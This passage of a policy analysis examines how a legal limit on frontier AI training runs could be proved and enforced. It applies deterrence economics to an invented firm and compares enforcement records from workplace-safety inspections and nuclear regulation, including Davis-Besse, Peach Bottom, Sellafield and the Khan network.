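Suppose the invented firm deletes its logs before the search on day 40, but investigators can still show that 120,000 chips ran for the whole period. At a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second each, the chips could have performed at most 4.1×10^26 operations. No cluster runs at its peak all the time, but the firm would have passed the limit of 10^26 if its chips averaged more than about 24 percent of peak speed. They actually averaged about 40 percent. A defense expert could point to badly run clusters that fall below 24 percent, especially in the first weeks, and a jury might hesitate to convict. That argument would be much weaker if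 the search came on day 120, because the firm would then have passed the limit at an average of only 8 percent. In either case, electricity readings could narrow the range.

An agency deciding whether a breach was more likely than not could reasonably find one on the day-40 evidence. It could then order the run to stop while prosecutors looked for copies of the logs.

Capability tests leave more room for doubt. A government expert might give a seized model a hacking task 50 times and see three successes, while a defense expert sees none in 50 attempts. Even if both ran the same test, all three successes would fall in the government's half by chance about one time in eight. The prosecutor could argue that a single real success proves the capacity, while the defense could respond that the government's expert gave too many hints or used tools the developer never had. Jurors would have to decide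 what "capacity" means as well as which expert to believe.

Judges limit the expert testimony a jury may hear. Under the federal rules of evidence, the side calling an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. Tests for dangerous capabilities are new and change often, so defense lawyers would challenge testimony based on them. An expert also may not tell a criminal jury whether the defendant had the required mental state. In *Diaz v. United States* (2024), however, the Supreme Court allowed an agent to testify that most people who drive drugs across the border know they are carrying them. By the same reasoning, an engineer could probably testify that most people who manage a 120,000-chip run know roughly how many operations it will use.

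The defense must be able to repeat the tests, which requires access to the model or something close to it. That access is hard to grant if the charge is that the model is too dangerous to exist, and harder if the test questions concern biological weapons. Judges can restrict who sees sensitive material, and the Classified Information Procedures Act lets them approve unclassified summaries of secret evidence if the defendant can still mount substantially the same defense. If a summary doesn't meet that standard and the government refuses to disclose the original, the judge can dismiss the charge.

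## Which penalties would deter an AI company or its executives?

Fines and prison sentences usually come after an illegal training run, so much of their value lies in deterring other developers from attempting one. The fines in current bills are too small to deter a company that expects to earn billions from a model. A much larger fine could deter it if it had the money to pay, and so could a high chance that the authorities would stop the run before it earned anything. The threat of prison can influence executives who would barely be affected by a fine on the company, but research on deterrence suggests that the chance of getting caught matters more than the length of the sentence.

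### Comparing the gain with the expected sanction

The standard economic account of deterrence comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker assumed that people commit an offense when they expect to do better from it than from other uses of their time and money. If the offense brings in *Y*, the penalty is *f* and the probability of conviction is *p*, the offender's expected utility is

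*EU* = *p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*)

Here *U* is the value the offender places on a sum of money. For a risk-neutral offender, who cares only about the average result, the formula reduces to *Y* − *pf*. The threat deters that offender when the expected sanction, *pf*, is larger than the gain.

Suppose the outsider in the invented case would gain $2 billion after paying for its run. A fine of $1 million a day for 120 days comes to $120 million. If the firm thinks it has a 50 percent chance of getting caught, the expected fine is $60 million, or 3 percent of the gain. The firm would go ahead even if it were certain to be caught, because the full fine is only 6 percent of the gain.

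The fine would have to exceed $4 billion, or about $33 million a day, if the chance were 50 percent, and $20 billion if it were 10 percent. The EU's maximum of 3 percent of worldwide turnover reaches $4 billion only for a company with turnover above $133 billion.

Delay weakens the deterrent further. If the firm can invest its money at 10 percent a year, a $4 billion fine paid five years later costs it only about $2.5 billion today. The fine would have to be about $6.4 billion to have the same effect as $4 billion paid immediately.

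A court could instead try to take away whatever the firm gained. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, warns that if the court underestimates the gain even slightly, the offender still profits. In his example, an offender gains $1,000 from an act that does $1 million of harm. If the court puts the gain at $950 and takes that amount, the offender keeps $50. A court that valued the invented firm's $2 billion gain at $1.9 billion would leave it $100 million ahead, even if the authorities caught every offender. Shavell would set the fine at the harm divided by the probability of imposing it, so $100 of harm with a 25 percent chance of punishment leads to a fine of $400. That rule is hard to apply to frontier training because nobody can reliably estimate the expected harm.

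### How a stop order changes the sum

A firm that is only fined keeps its model, but it loses that too if the authorities stop the run and take the weights. If they did this on day 40, the invented firm would have spent about $230 million on its 120,000 chips, at the assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, and would have no model.

With a 50 percent chance of a stop on day 40 and no fine, the run is worth $885 million to the firm on average (half of $2 billion, minus half of $230 million). The firm still has a financial reason to go ahead, but the fine needed to deter it falls from $4 billion to about $1.8 billion. The table gives the results for other probabilities.

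| Chance of getting caught | Fine needed if the firm keeps the model | Fine needed if authorities stop the run on day 40 and take the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $20 billion | $17.8 billion |
| 25 percent | $8 billion | $5.8 billion |
| 50 percent | $4 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 90 percent | $2.2 billion | None |

Stopping the run affects the firm's decision as much as an extra fine of about $2.2 billion would, without the authorities having to collect it. It has little effect if they find only one run in ten, but if they find nine in ten by day 40, the average run loses money even without a fine.

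These figures assume that the firm obeys an order to stop. Once it has received the order, the authorities know where it is, so the penalty for disobeying doesn't need to be increased to account for the chance of escaping detection. The penalty still has to exceed the roughly $2.2 billion the firm would gain by finishing the run. At the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $10 million a day, ignoring the order for the remaining 80 days would cost $800 million. The firm would have a stronger reason to comply if its managers faced prison or the data center cut the power.

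A commercial outsider would also have trouble staying hidden. To earn $2 billion, it must sell the model or services built on it, and customers and rivals will ask how a firm with no license trained such a capable system. So the chance that it is eventually detected may be much higher than the chance that it is detected by day 40. But late detection can't prevent the model from being created, and an outsider that wanted the model only for its own secret research would avoid most of this risk.

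### When fines run out

A fine can't take more than the offender has. Shavell gives the example of a person with $5,000 who would gain $100 from an act and has a 1 percent chance of punishment. Even a fine that took everything this person owns would be an expected sanction of only $50, so no fine would deter them. Similarly, a start-up with $1 billion in the bank and a 25 percent chance of getting caught faces an expected sanction of at most $250 million. If it hopes to make $2 billion, raising the statutory fine from $4 billion to $40 billion won't deter it. Its investors normally lose only what they put in.

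Shavell (1985), in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, uses this limit to explain when prison is worth its cost. The fine needed to deter rises with the offender's private benefit and the chance of escaping punishment, and at some point it exceeds the offender's assets. When the offender can afford the fine, Shavell prefers it to prison, because the state could shorten a prison term, raise the fine and deter the same number of people at less cost to society. Becker's accounting supports this preference, because a fine moves money from the offender to the public, while prison uses up guards, buildings and the prisoner's working years.

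By this reasoning, the case for prison is strongest against a poorly funded outsider. An established developer could pay several billion dollars, and *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1984) finds that the best fine is higher for a wealthy group than for a poorer one. For such companies, a legislature could therefore achieve more deterrence with fines tied to turnover before it needed prison.

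Deterring executives is a separate problem, because shareholders pay the company's fine. A company can also raise a manager's salary to cover a personal fine, but it can't serve a prison sentence for them. Take an executive whose 1 percent stake in the invented firm's gain is worth $20 million. If the authorities detect half of such runs, charge the executive in half of those cases and win half of the trials, the chance of conviction is 12.5 percent. Prison would deter this executive only if it seemed worse than losing $160 million. Many people would consider ten years in prison worse than that, but fewer would consider six months worse. For a founder with a 20 percent stake, the figure is $3.2 billion.

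Becker observes that prison generally costs high earners more because they give up more income. But money may be a poor measure of how much a penalty would deter someone who mainly wants to be the first to build a technology.

#### Harm too large to repay

Suppose an unlicensed run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, so the expected harm is $10 billion. If the developer were liable only after a disaster, it would need $10 trillion in assets for the threat of liability to match that expected harm. Shavell shows that penalizing the dangerous act requires much smaller assets, because the penalty can be based on the expected harm. Even so, if the chance of punishment were 50 percent, the fine would have to be $20 billion, more than all but the largest technology companies could pay.

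Money can't repair some harm. If a model helps someone start a pandemic, punishing its developer might warn others but wouldn't bring anyone back. The threat of punishment after a disaster also works poorly on a developer who sincerely believes the model is safe, because that developer sees almost no chance of being punished. A penalty for training above the limit avoids this weakness, since the developer knows how large the training run is.

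Some people will not be deterred by any threat. Shavell argues that if an offender's benefit exceeds the worst available sanction, punishment adds to society's losses without deterring that person. In his model, the state should not punish such a person at all, though he sets aside the benefit of keeping a dangerous person locked up. A developer who believed that advanced AI would bring immortality or lasting political power could be in this position. The state would have to stop that person physically, by controlling access to chips or cutting the power.

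### Certainty or severity?

In Becker's formula, doubling the probability of conviction deters a risk-neutral offender as much as doubling the penalty. Because detection costs money, it seems efficient to catch very few people and punish them very harshly. In *Criminal choice, nonmonetary sanctions and marginal deterrence*, Wilde calls this a conundrum that has troubled scholars since Becker's essay.

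This approach would be especially unsuitable for frontier training. A city can tolerate undetected littering if the total stays low, but one undetected training run might cause a catastrophe. There are also so few runs that monitoring them more closely should cost little compared with the sums at stake.

The evidence also counts against relying on harsh sentences. In *Deterrence*, Nagin reviews research on crime and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. He considers five studies of imprisonment convincing. The first was a randomized trial of ways to make people pay overdue court fines. The immediate threat of even a short time in jail worked so well that the researchers called it "the miracle of the cells". The second examined California's three-strikes law, under which a third serious offense could bring 25 years or more. Arrest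 rates were about 20 percent lower among people with two strikes than among comparable people with one, but the cost of the long sentences probably far exceeded the benefit.

The other three studies found no deterrent effect. One examined longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia. The other two followed young people as they became old enough to be tried as adults. In one of these, young men estimated their risk of jail for car theft to be 5.2 percentage points higher after reaching that age, but the study found no convincing change in the offenses they reported committing.

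Nagin infers that the first months of a prison term deter more than additional years on an already long sentence. If this applies to AI, raising the maximum sentence from 10 years to 20 would achieve little. A realistic prospect of one year in prison might achieve much more if executives had previously expected only a fine on the company.

Nagin's evidence on policing is stronger. In a randomized trial, police roughly doubled their patrols at places with a lot of crime, and crime calls there fell by 6 to 13 percent. Nagin thinks police deter mainly as sentinels, whose visible presence makes a crime look too risky to attempt, and only secondarily by catching people afterward. Meters, chip records and regular visits could deter violations at a large data center in the same way.

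#### From street crime to AI companies

Most of this research is about street crime. A frontier training run takes months of planning, and lawyers and accountants can tell the firm what it risks, so companies should respond more to the size of a penalty than the young men in these studies did. The findings on visible policing may also apply less to AI companies. Nagin gives the example of Denmark in 1944, when German soldiers arrested the entire police force. Robberies rose sharply, but crimes such as fraud were less affected. Unlicensed training is like fraud in that police on the street would never see it.

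For AI companies, the certainty of punishment probably still matters more than its severity. This is partly because, as Shavell argues, large fines lose their force when offenders can't pay them, while a higher chance of a fine they can pay always adds to the threat. Nagin suggests another reason, that people can lose friends, jobs and social standing when they are arrested, whatever sentence follows. An AI company under investigation might likewise lose customers, investors and researchers long before trial. These losses would hurt an established developer more than an unknown outsider.

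Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the speed of punishment matters for deterrence. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler 2024) ranks it second, behind certainty and ahead of severity. Nagin notes that speed is hard to measure, and that its effect is unclear even in theory because some people would rather get a prison term over with. For training runs, speed matters mainly because a quick response can still stop the model.

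A developer responds to the probability of being caught that it perceives, which may differ from the real one. Shavell points out that enforcers rarely publish the odds and that people judge small probabilities badly. Because there would be only a handful of possible licensees, an agency could tell each company what it monitors and what would trigger a search. An outsider planning in secret would learn of the risk only if the agency publicized its successes.

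### What inspections do to companies

Workplace safety provides better evidence about companies, because regulators have chosen some workplaces to inspect by lottery. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) reported in congressional testimony with the same title that the inspected firms had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs. The improvement lasted at least five years.

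The researchers found no significant effect on survival, jobs or sales. But their estimate for sales ranged from a fall of 8.4 percent to a rise of 8.8 percent, so they couldn't rule out moderate harm to business.

The study counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the companies' own safety logs, because inspectors often make companies keep better logs, and injuries then appear to rise. Levine describes how the injury rates reported by very large factories more than doubled in the late 1980s after regulators imposed multimillion-dollar fines for poor record-keeping. An AI agency could similarly misread a jump in reported incidents after an inspection, which might be a sign of more honest reporting.

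A larger federal trial had a weaker result. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary from the foundation that funded the work, covers 13,251 dangerous workplaces entered in a lottery for inspection between 2001 and 2010. Being selected reduced injuries that led to days off work by 3 percent over about four years, or 4 percent at the workplaces that inspectors visited. The p-value was 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

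*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), a later paper by the same researchers, estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction compared with the 4 percent they found earlier. The methods differ, and one likely reason for the gap is that inspectors later visited 24 percent of the workplaces that had not been chosen, which the 4 percent figure is not adjusted for. The smaller estimate deserves at least as much weight, because it came from the analysis the researchers had specified in advance. The 2023 paper also finds that better targeting could have prevented up to twice as many injuries. An AI agency would gain less from targeting, since it could afford to inspect every licensed cluster.

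These trials support inspecting license holders that make careless mistakes or neglect their safety procedures. They are much weaker evidence about a company that deliberately breaks a license condition because it expects to earn a billion dollars. The California sample consisted of single-site firms with an average of 34 employees, which already had a financial reason to prevent injuries. That study also measured only the effects on firms that inspectors visited. Levine acknowledges that it could not detect whether fear of a visit changed behavior elsewhere, and deterring an outsider would depend on that fear.

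#### Corporate crime more broadly

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of corporate crime. It sorted the studies into four groups, covering laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and combinations of these. Among the single approaches, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and that result varied with the type of study. Combined approaches had a consistent, significant effect on both companies and individuals. The paper recommends regular inspections with a cooperative or educational element, as part of a mix of measures.

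This favors a licensing agency that can refer cases to prosecutors over either an agency or prosecutors alone. But it is not strong evidence. The research organization 3ie, which grades reviews of this kind, gives the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues a "low" confidence rating. Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, accepts that most of the tests they combined have limits. Studies may also fail to find that punishment works on its own because prosecutors rarely punish large companies severely. "Corporate crime" ranges from pollution to price-fixing, and few of those offenses could give one company a decisive lead over all its rivals.

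Schell-Busey and colleagues compare the mixed approach to "pulling levers", a strategy Boston police developed against gang violence. As Nagin describes it, police met with the gangs and warned them that any serious violence would expose the whole group to every available legal penalty, including charges for unrelated drug dealing. Early estimates of its effects in other cities were very large, but later ones were more modest. An AI agency could give a small group of companies a similar warning, backed by revocation, fines and prosecution, though threatening to prosecute unrelated offenses would invite claims of political abuse.

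### How strong penalties can discourage lawful work

Penalties can also discourage useful acts that the law allows. In Shavell's analysis, a rule that punishes only undesirable acts has this effect only if courts can make mistakes, because some people will then give up useful acts to be safe. His example is a lost hiker who won't enter an empty cabin to phone for help because a court might treat it as a break-in.

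An AI researcher could face the same problem as the hiker. Suppose she plans a lawful run of 8×10^25 operations, which might exceed 10^26 if a court counted repeated calculations. If she would pay $10 million to avoid a prison sentence and thinks the chance of a wrongful conviction is 1 percent, her expected cost is $100,000. She will drop the project if it would bring her only $50,000, even if it would be worth millions to patients or to her employer. A vague ban on dangerous capabilities would worry even more people, including safety researchers who look for such capabilities in order to remove them.

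No country has enforced a ban on frontier training, so nobody knows how large this effect would be. A limit of 10^26 operations should cause little direct loss, but with a limit of 10^24, which some proposals favor, many more companies would have to worry about how a prosecutor might count operations.

#### Staff who stop writing things down

A second danger is that employees stop reporting problems. Because written warnings can help convict a manager of recklessness, lawyers may tell staff to raise concerns by phone, and managers may prefer not to hear them at all. Shavell also cites research showing that higher sanctions can lead offenders to spend more to avoid punishment.

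A larger penalty can fail to add deterrence if it makes employees afraid to talk to investigators. Suppose Congress doubles a $4 billion fine to $8 billion, and employees' silence cuts the chance of detection from 50 percent to 25 percent. The expected fine stays at $2 billion, and the agency loses the warnings that would have let it stop a training run early.

### Safe harbors, rewards and leniency

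A safe harbor is a rule that protects people who follow specified steps. For training, the agency could publish one method of counting operations and promise that anyone who used it honestly and stayed below the limit would face no penalty, even if another method gave a higher total. The researcher with the 8×10^25 run could then go ahead. Some developers would design their runs to finish just under the limit, so it would need a margin of safety.

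The law could also bar prosecutors from using a safety report against the employee who promptly made it, while leaving them free to use chip logs and other records. Extending this protection to managers who ignored the report would go too far, because prosecutors would lose some of the best evidence of recklessness.

Whistleblower rewards make detection more likely by giving insiders a reason to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10 to 30 percent of the money collected when a tip leads to sanctions above $1 million. On a $4 billion fine, that would be $400 million to $1.2 billion, probably more than an engineer would lose in company shares and future earnings. But the most valuable tip is one that stops a training run on day 20. At that point there may be no large fine to share, and the firm may be nearly bankrupt. A training law would therefore need a fixed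 reward from public funds. It would also need penalties for deliberately false tips, since a rival could use one to interrupt a lawful run.

Leniency gives offenders a reason to report themselves, and export authorities already offer it to companies that disclose their own violations. Suppose the invented firm has finished its training run and has a 50 percent chance of getting caught. If caught, it would lose the model, worth $2 billion, and another $4 billion. Staying silent would therefore cost it $3 billion on average. Reporting itself and surrendering the model would cost it less if the fine were below $1 billion.

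The discount for self-reporting must not be too generous. If confessing brought a full pardon, a firm could train illegally, test the model, and confess only if it turned out to be worthless. Reducing the fine for early reporting, rather than waiving it, would preserve some deterrence, and the reduction could shrink the longer the run continued before the firm reported it.

The US Justice Department's antitrust program offers immunity from prosecution to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses and cooperates, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. A developer training a frontier model illegally would also need others to take part, including a data-center operator, a chip supplier and dozens of engineers. An operator earning ordinary rent has far less reason than the developer to risk prison for the model.

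## What does the enforcement record of nuclear regulation show?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) resolves nearly every breach by a license holder without prosecution, and usually without a fine. Keeping a plant shut has cost operators far more than any penalty, and the best-known criminal cases have involved lying to the regulator. Unlicensed work on nuclear weapons carries much longer prison terms. But after the best-known illegal supply network was exposed, courts convicted only a few of its members, most of whom spent little time in prison.

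### The tools in the Atomic Energy Act

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and later statutes let the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) license reactors and radioactive materials, inspect license holders and respond to breaches. The NRC stations its own resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. The United States has 95 operating reactors, and even those with the best records each receive thousands of hours of inspection, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

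At reactors, the NRC usually grades a breach by how much it raised the risk of an accident. As a rough guide, a finding is green if the breach adds less than one in a million to the yearly probability of damage to the reactor core. It is white if the breach adds between one in a million and one in 100,000, yellow if it adds up to one in 10,000, and red if it adds more. The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2024 explains that some breaches get a severity level instead, from IV (the least serious) to I. The agency uses these levels when a breach had actual safety or security consequences, got in the way of its oversight, or was willful.

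The NRC uses "willful" to cover both deliberate misconduct and careless disregard, which is broader than the usual criminal standard of willfulness. The agency can raise the severity level of a willful breach because it depends on license holders and their staff to tell it the truth.

The NRC usually responds to a serious breach with a notice of violation, which it can combine with a civil penalty. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* (2026) puts the maximum at $372,240 per violation per day. Companies can often avoid paying anything. The NRC may waive the penalty for a company's first nonwillful level III violation in two years if the company corrects it, and for later ones if the company also found the problem itself. A training law could offer a similar discount for self-reporting.

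The NRC can also issue orders that change, suspend or revoke a license, or that ban a person from the industry. The NRC explains that it can't bring criminal charges, but its Office of Investigations can issue subpoenas and refer cases to the Justice Department. The U.S. Code's *Violation of specific sections* and the provision after it cover both the ten-year offense of running a reactor without a license and a catch-all crime of willfully breaking the Act's other rules. The catch-all crime carries up to two years in prison, or up to 20 if the offender meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

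### An ordinary year at the NRC

In 2025 the NRC took 71 escalated enforcement actions, its term for responses to more serious violations, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). In 56 of them it issued a notice without a penalty. It proposed civil penalties in only 12, none of them for a reactor. The penalties averaged about $17,000, and their total of $203,400 is less than the maximum penalty for one violation on one day.

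The year before was similar, with 73 escalated actions and 14 proposed penalties worth $188,000. The NRC also issued five orders in 2024. Three of them recorded settlements, one imposed a penalty, one barred a person from the industry, and none suspended or revoked a license.

Minor breaches are much more common. The NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* lists 364 at reactors in the year to September 2025, and the agency issued formal citations for only two of them. Reactors also had seven violations linked to white findings and none linked to yellow or red ones.

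The NRC considers the low number of penalties a good sign because, in its view, it means that most companies find and correct their own mistakes. But a lenient regulator would also issue few penalties. The number of recorded violations also depends on how hard inspectors look. The NRC says that minor violations per reactor probably rose between 2022 and 2024 because inspectors had returned to the plants in normal numbers after the pandemic. The total then fell by a fifth in 2025, which could mean safer plants or lighter inspection. An AI agency that relied mainly on remote reports might likewise record few violations because it failed to detect them.

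Two cases show how leniently the NRC can treat a license holder. International Isotopes imported and handled nuclear material without following the terms of its authorization, and the NRC proposed a $45,000 penalty. At the Quad Cities plant in Illinois, the agency alleged six violations after workers left a reactor valve in the wrong position. It agreed not to cite or fine the company in return for wide-ranging corrections. The NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report* describes what appears to be the same event and finds that a senior operator deliberately submitted inaccurate documents.

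#### Investigations and referrals

The investigations office closed 62 investigations in the year to September 2025. Ten were about false statements, and 25 were about discrimination against workers who had raised safety concerns. Its annual report mentions one prosecution under the Atomic Energy Act but does not give the number of cases the office referred to prosecutors. In calendar year 2024, the office found willful wrongdoing in nine cases and did not substantiate it in 41.

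Individuals are often punished more severely than their employers. In 2024 the NRC settled with the Mistras Group, a testing company, over deliberately falsified calibration certificates, without citing or fining it. The Department of Justice's *Two Men Sentenced for Falsifying Documents Related to Testing of Equipment* reports that two men were convicted of felonies for creating the same type of false certificate. The NRC also barred a radiography manager from licensed work for three years for deliberately sending a worker out without the required second person, according to its *2024 Individual Actions*.

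Even a prosecution may end in a much smaller charge. Mark Kazee moved equipment containing radioactive material from his licensed employer to an unlicensed company he partly owned, without recording the transfer. The Department of Justice originally brought charges carrying up to 42 years in prison. Kazee pleaded guilty to an offense with a maximum of two years, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2024).

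Ordinary enforcement would be too slow for a frontier training run. In 2024 the NRC took an average of 101 days to process a serious case that didn't need its investigators. Cases that did need them took an average of 229 days, counted from the investigators' report. In version A of the invented case, where the licensee trains past its compulsory stop on day 60, even the shorter process would end about 40 days after the model was finished. An AI agency would need to issue an order before deciding on penalties.

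### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant near Oak Harbor, Ohio, found a pineapple-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). The reactor's water contains boric acid to help control the nuclear reaction, and some of this water had leaked through a crack in the lid and corroded the steel. Only a steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the water, which was at about 2,000 pounds per square inch.

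The NRC already knew that this type of reactor could crack. In August 2001 it told operators to report on the risk, and those that did not plan to inspect their reactor lids by December 31 had to justify running past that date. FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to delay its inspection until a shutdown scheduled for early 2002. It sent the NRC five letters arguing that its earlier inspections were good enough. Prosecutors alleged that the company falsely claimed in these letters that its engineers had been able to inspect certain areas and had finished their corrosion checks.

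NRC staff had drafted an order to close the plant by the end of the year, but they agreed to let it run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that they did so partly to limit the company's losses. The power to stop a dangerous activity is of little use if officials accept the operator's account and worry about the operator's costs.

Resident inspectors had missed signs of the leak as well. Rust and boric acid were clogging air filters in the reactor building so fast that workers had to change them every day or two instead of about once a month. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office found that NRC staff had known of such problems but had not recognized what they meant. The agency had also given Davis-Besse less attention because it considered the plant a good performer. The inspectors lacked the knowledge or suspicion to interpret the evidence, and an AI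 inspector who sees an odd test result in a developer's records could have the same problem.

#### Penalties and trials

The NRC proposed a civil penalty of $5.45 million in 2005, its largest at the time. In January 2006 the company accepted a deferred-prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back charges as long as a company meets certain conditions. It admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and agreed to pay $28 million. More than $23 million of this was fines, and $4.3 million went to community projects such as restoring wetlands.

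The Justice Department said the amount reflected the revenue the company had gained by delaying the inspection. By Shavell's reasoning, that is too little to deter a company that expects to escape detection some of the time. But the plant stayed shut for two years, and repairs and replacement electricity cost roughly $600 million, nearly 18 times the two penalties combined. An operator that understood the risk of such losses would have had a much stronger reason to inspect the lid than the fines provided.

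Prosecutors charged two former employees, David Geisen and Andrew Siemaszko, and a former contractor, Rodney Cook. Another engineer made his own deferred-prosecution agreement. Juries convicted Geisen in 2007 and Siemaszko in 2008 on some of the charges and acquitted Cook of all of them. Both convicted men received probation and small fines. No senior executive stood trial, so the individuals punished were people who had worked on the letters.

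The NRC had also banned Geisen from the industry for five years, and he challenged the ban before the agency's own administrative judges. In 2009 a majority of them overturned it because the staff had not proved that he knew the letters were false. The NRC lost even though its standard of proof was lower than the one prosecutors had met. Its order alleged actual knowledge, whereas the criminal jury could convict him for deliberately avoiding the truth. A law on AI training could likewise lose the benefit of a lower standard of proof if it required the agency to prove a more demanding mental state.

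### Peach Bottom

The NRC acted much faster at Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania. In late March 1987 it received a tip from an insider that control-room operators were sleeping on duty, and within about a week it ordered the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to close the plant. According to the order, operators had slept or neglected their work for at least five months, especially on night shifts. The NRC's resident inspectors had not stopped the problem.

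The NRC ordered the shutdown because it had decided that it could not trust Philadelphia Electric to run the plant safely. It did not have to prove a crime or wait for an accident. The order took effect at once, and the company then had to show that it had changed. It replaced senior managers and retrained its operators, and the NRC allowed the first reactor to restart in the spring of 1989, about two years after the order. Before the restart, the NRC also fined the company $1.25 million and imposed small fines on more than 30 operators.

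The NRC had fined the company over earlier failings at Peach Bottom, apparently without changing how it ran the plant. The shutdown gave the company a stronger reason to change with each day of lost electricity sales. The shutdown worked partly because a power company can't move its reactor or sell the electricity elsewhere. But an AI firm that had already trained a valuable model might be able to keep using it secretly on other chips.

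### Sellafield and the British approach

Britain uses the criminal courts for some breaches that an American agency would handle itself. Sellafield, in northwest England, stores and processes nuclear waste and holds one of the world's largest stocks of plutonium. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which oversees the site, can bring its own prosecutions in England and Wales. In March 2024 it charged the operating company, Sellafield Ltd, with cybersecurity offenses covering 2019 to 2023.

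The company pleaded guilty in June to three offenses. It had failed to adequately protect sensitive nuclear information on its computer network and to arrange required annual checks of its systems. The regulator found no evidence that hackers had exploited the weaknesses. In October a court in London fined the company £332,500 and ordered it to pay about £53,000 in costs.

The case took about six months from charge to sentence, so a criminal prosecution need not be slower than an agency's process. A guilty plea helped, because prosecutors did not have to prove the company's conduct at trial. The regulator could also establish the offenses from the company's duties and records, as it can with license breaches. A charge of deceiving the regulator would probably have taken longer to prosecute.

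The fine was tiny for Sellafield Ltd, which spends more than £2 billion a year. A government body owns the company, so the fine mostly moved public money from one account to another. The conviction may still have embarrassed the company's managers, but a criminal court does not necessarily impose a larger penalty than an agency would.

### Bans on nuclear weapons and the 20-year comparison

The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions governing atomic weapons* bars anyone, in the United States or abroad, from knowingly taking part in developing, making, acquiring or possessing an atomic weapon, except as part of the government's program.

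Sanders and Casar say the 20-year maximum sentence in their AI bill is similar to the penalties for unlawful nuclear weapons work. Readers can check this claim against the table.

| Offense | Mental state | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon (42 U.S.C. 2122 and 2272) | Knowledge | 25 years to life |
| Using an atomic weapon, or possessing one and threatening to use it | Knowledge | 30 years to life |
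| Supporting a weapons program of a foreign terrorist power (18 U.S.C. 832) | Willfulness for taking part, knowledge for support | Up to 20 years |
| Running a reactor without a license (42 U.S.C. 2272) | Willfulness | Up to 10 years, or life with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation |
| Breaking the Sanders–Casar ban | Recklessness | Up to 20 years |

The sponsors are right about someone who helps another party's weapons program. The U.S. Code's *18 USC 832* sets a maximum of 20 years in prison for joining or supporting the nuclear program of a foreign terrorist power, meaning a designated terrorist group or a state sponsor of terrorism. The Code's *Explosives and Other Dangerous Articles* usually sets the same maximum for dangerous dealings in nuclear material, unless someone dies.

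They are wrong about the atomic weapons offense, which is the closest to their own because it also punishes making a forbidden thing. Its minimum sentence is longer than their maximum. Until December 2004, however, its maximum was normally ten years, the same as for running a reactor without a license.

The AI bill is stricter about mental state, since recklessness is enough to violate it. An atomic bomb is also much easier to recognize than a system that might lead to superintelligence, so a nuclear engineer has clearer notice of what the law forbids.

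Prison sentences can be far below the maximum. The American nuclear engineer Szuhsiung "Allen" Ho recruited US experts to help a Chinese state-owned company produce nuclear material without the US government's permission. He received two years in prison (TVA OIG, *U.S. Nuclear Engineer Sentenced to 24 Months in Prison*) for an offense that carried up to ten.

### Convictions in the Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, also ran a secret business that supplied nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His suppliers in Europe, Asia and Africa provided designs and parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. In October 2003 authorities intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and the business soon collapsed.

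Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Khan spent about five years under house arrest but never faced trial. Courts in other countries convicted at least seven of his associates.

| Person | Country | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Henk Slebos | Netherlands | One year in prison, eight months of it suspended, at his 2005 trial |
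| Gerhard Wisser | South Africa | 18 years, all suspended (2007) |
| Daniel Geiges | South Africa | 13 years, all suspended (2008) |
| Gotthard Lerch | Germany | Five and a half years, with credit for earlier custody (2008) |
| Urs Tinner | Switzerland | 50 months, already served before trial (2012) |
| Marco Tinner | Switzerland | 41 months, already served before trial (2012) |
| Friedrich Tinner | Switzerland | Two years, suspended (2012) |

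Malaysia held another leading member, the businessman B. S. A. Tahir, for about four years under a security law and then released him without trial. These outcomes look lenient for a network that helped three governments pursue nuclear weapons.

One reason is that prosecutors in each country had only part of the scheme to work with. A supplier might have made a few parts in one country, shipped them through a second, and never seen the finished centrifuge. Many parts also had ordinary industrial uses. Prosecutors often relied on export laws, which carried lower penalties than a ban on making weapons. Pakistan also refused to let foreign investigators question A. Q. Khan, who connected all the suppliers.

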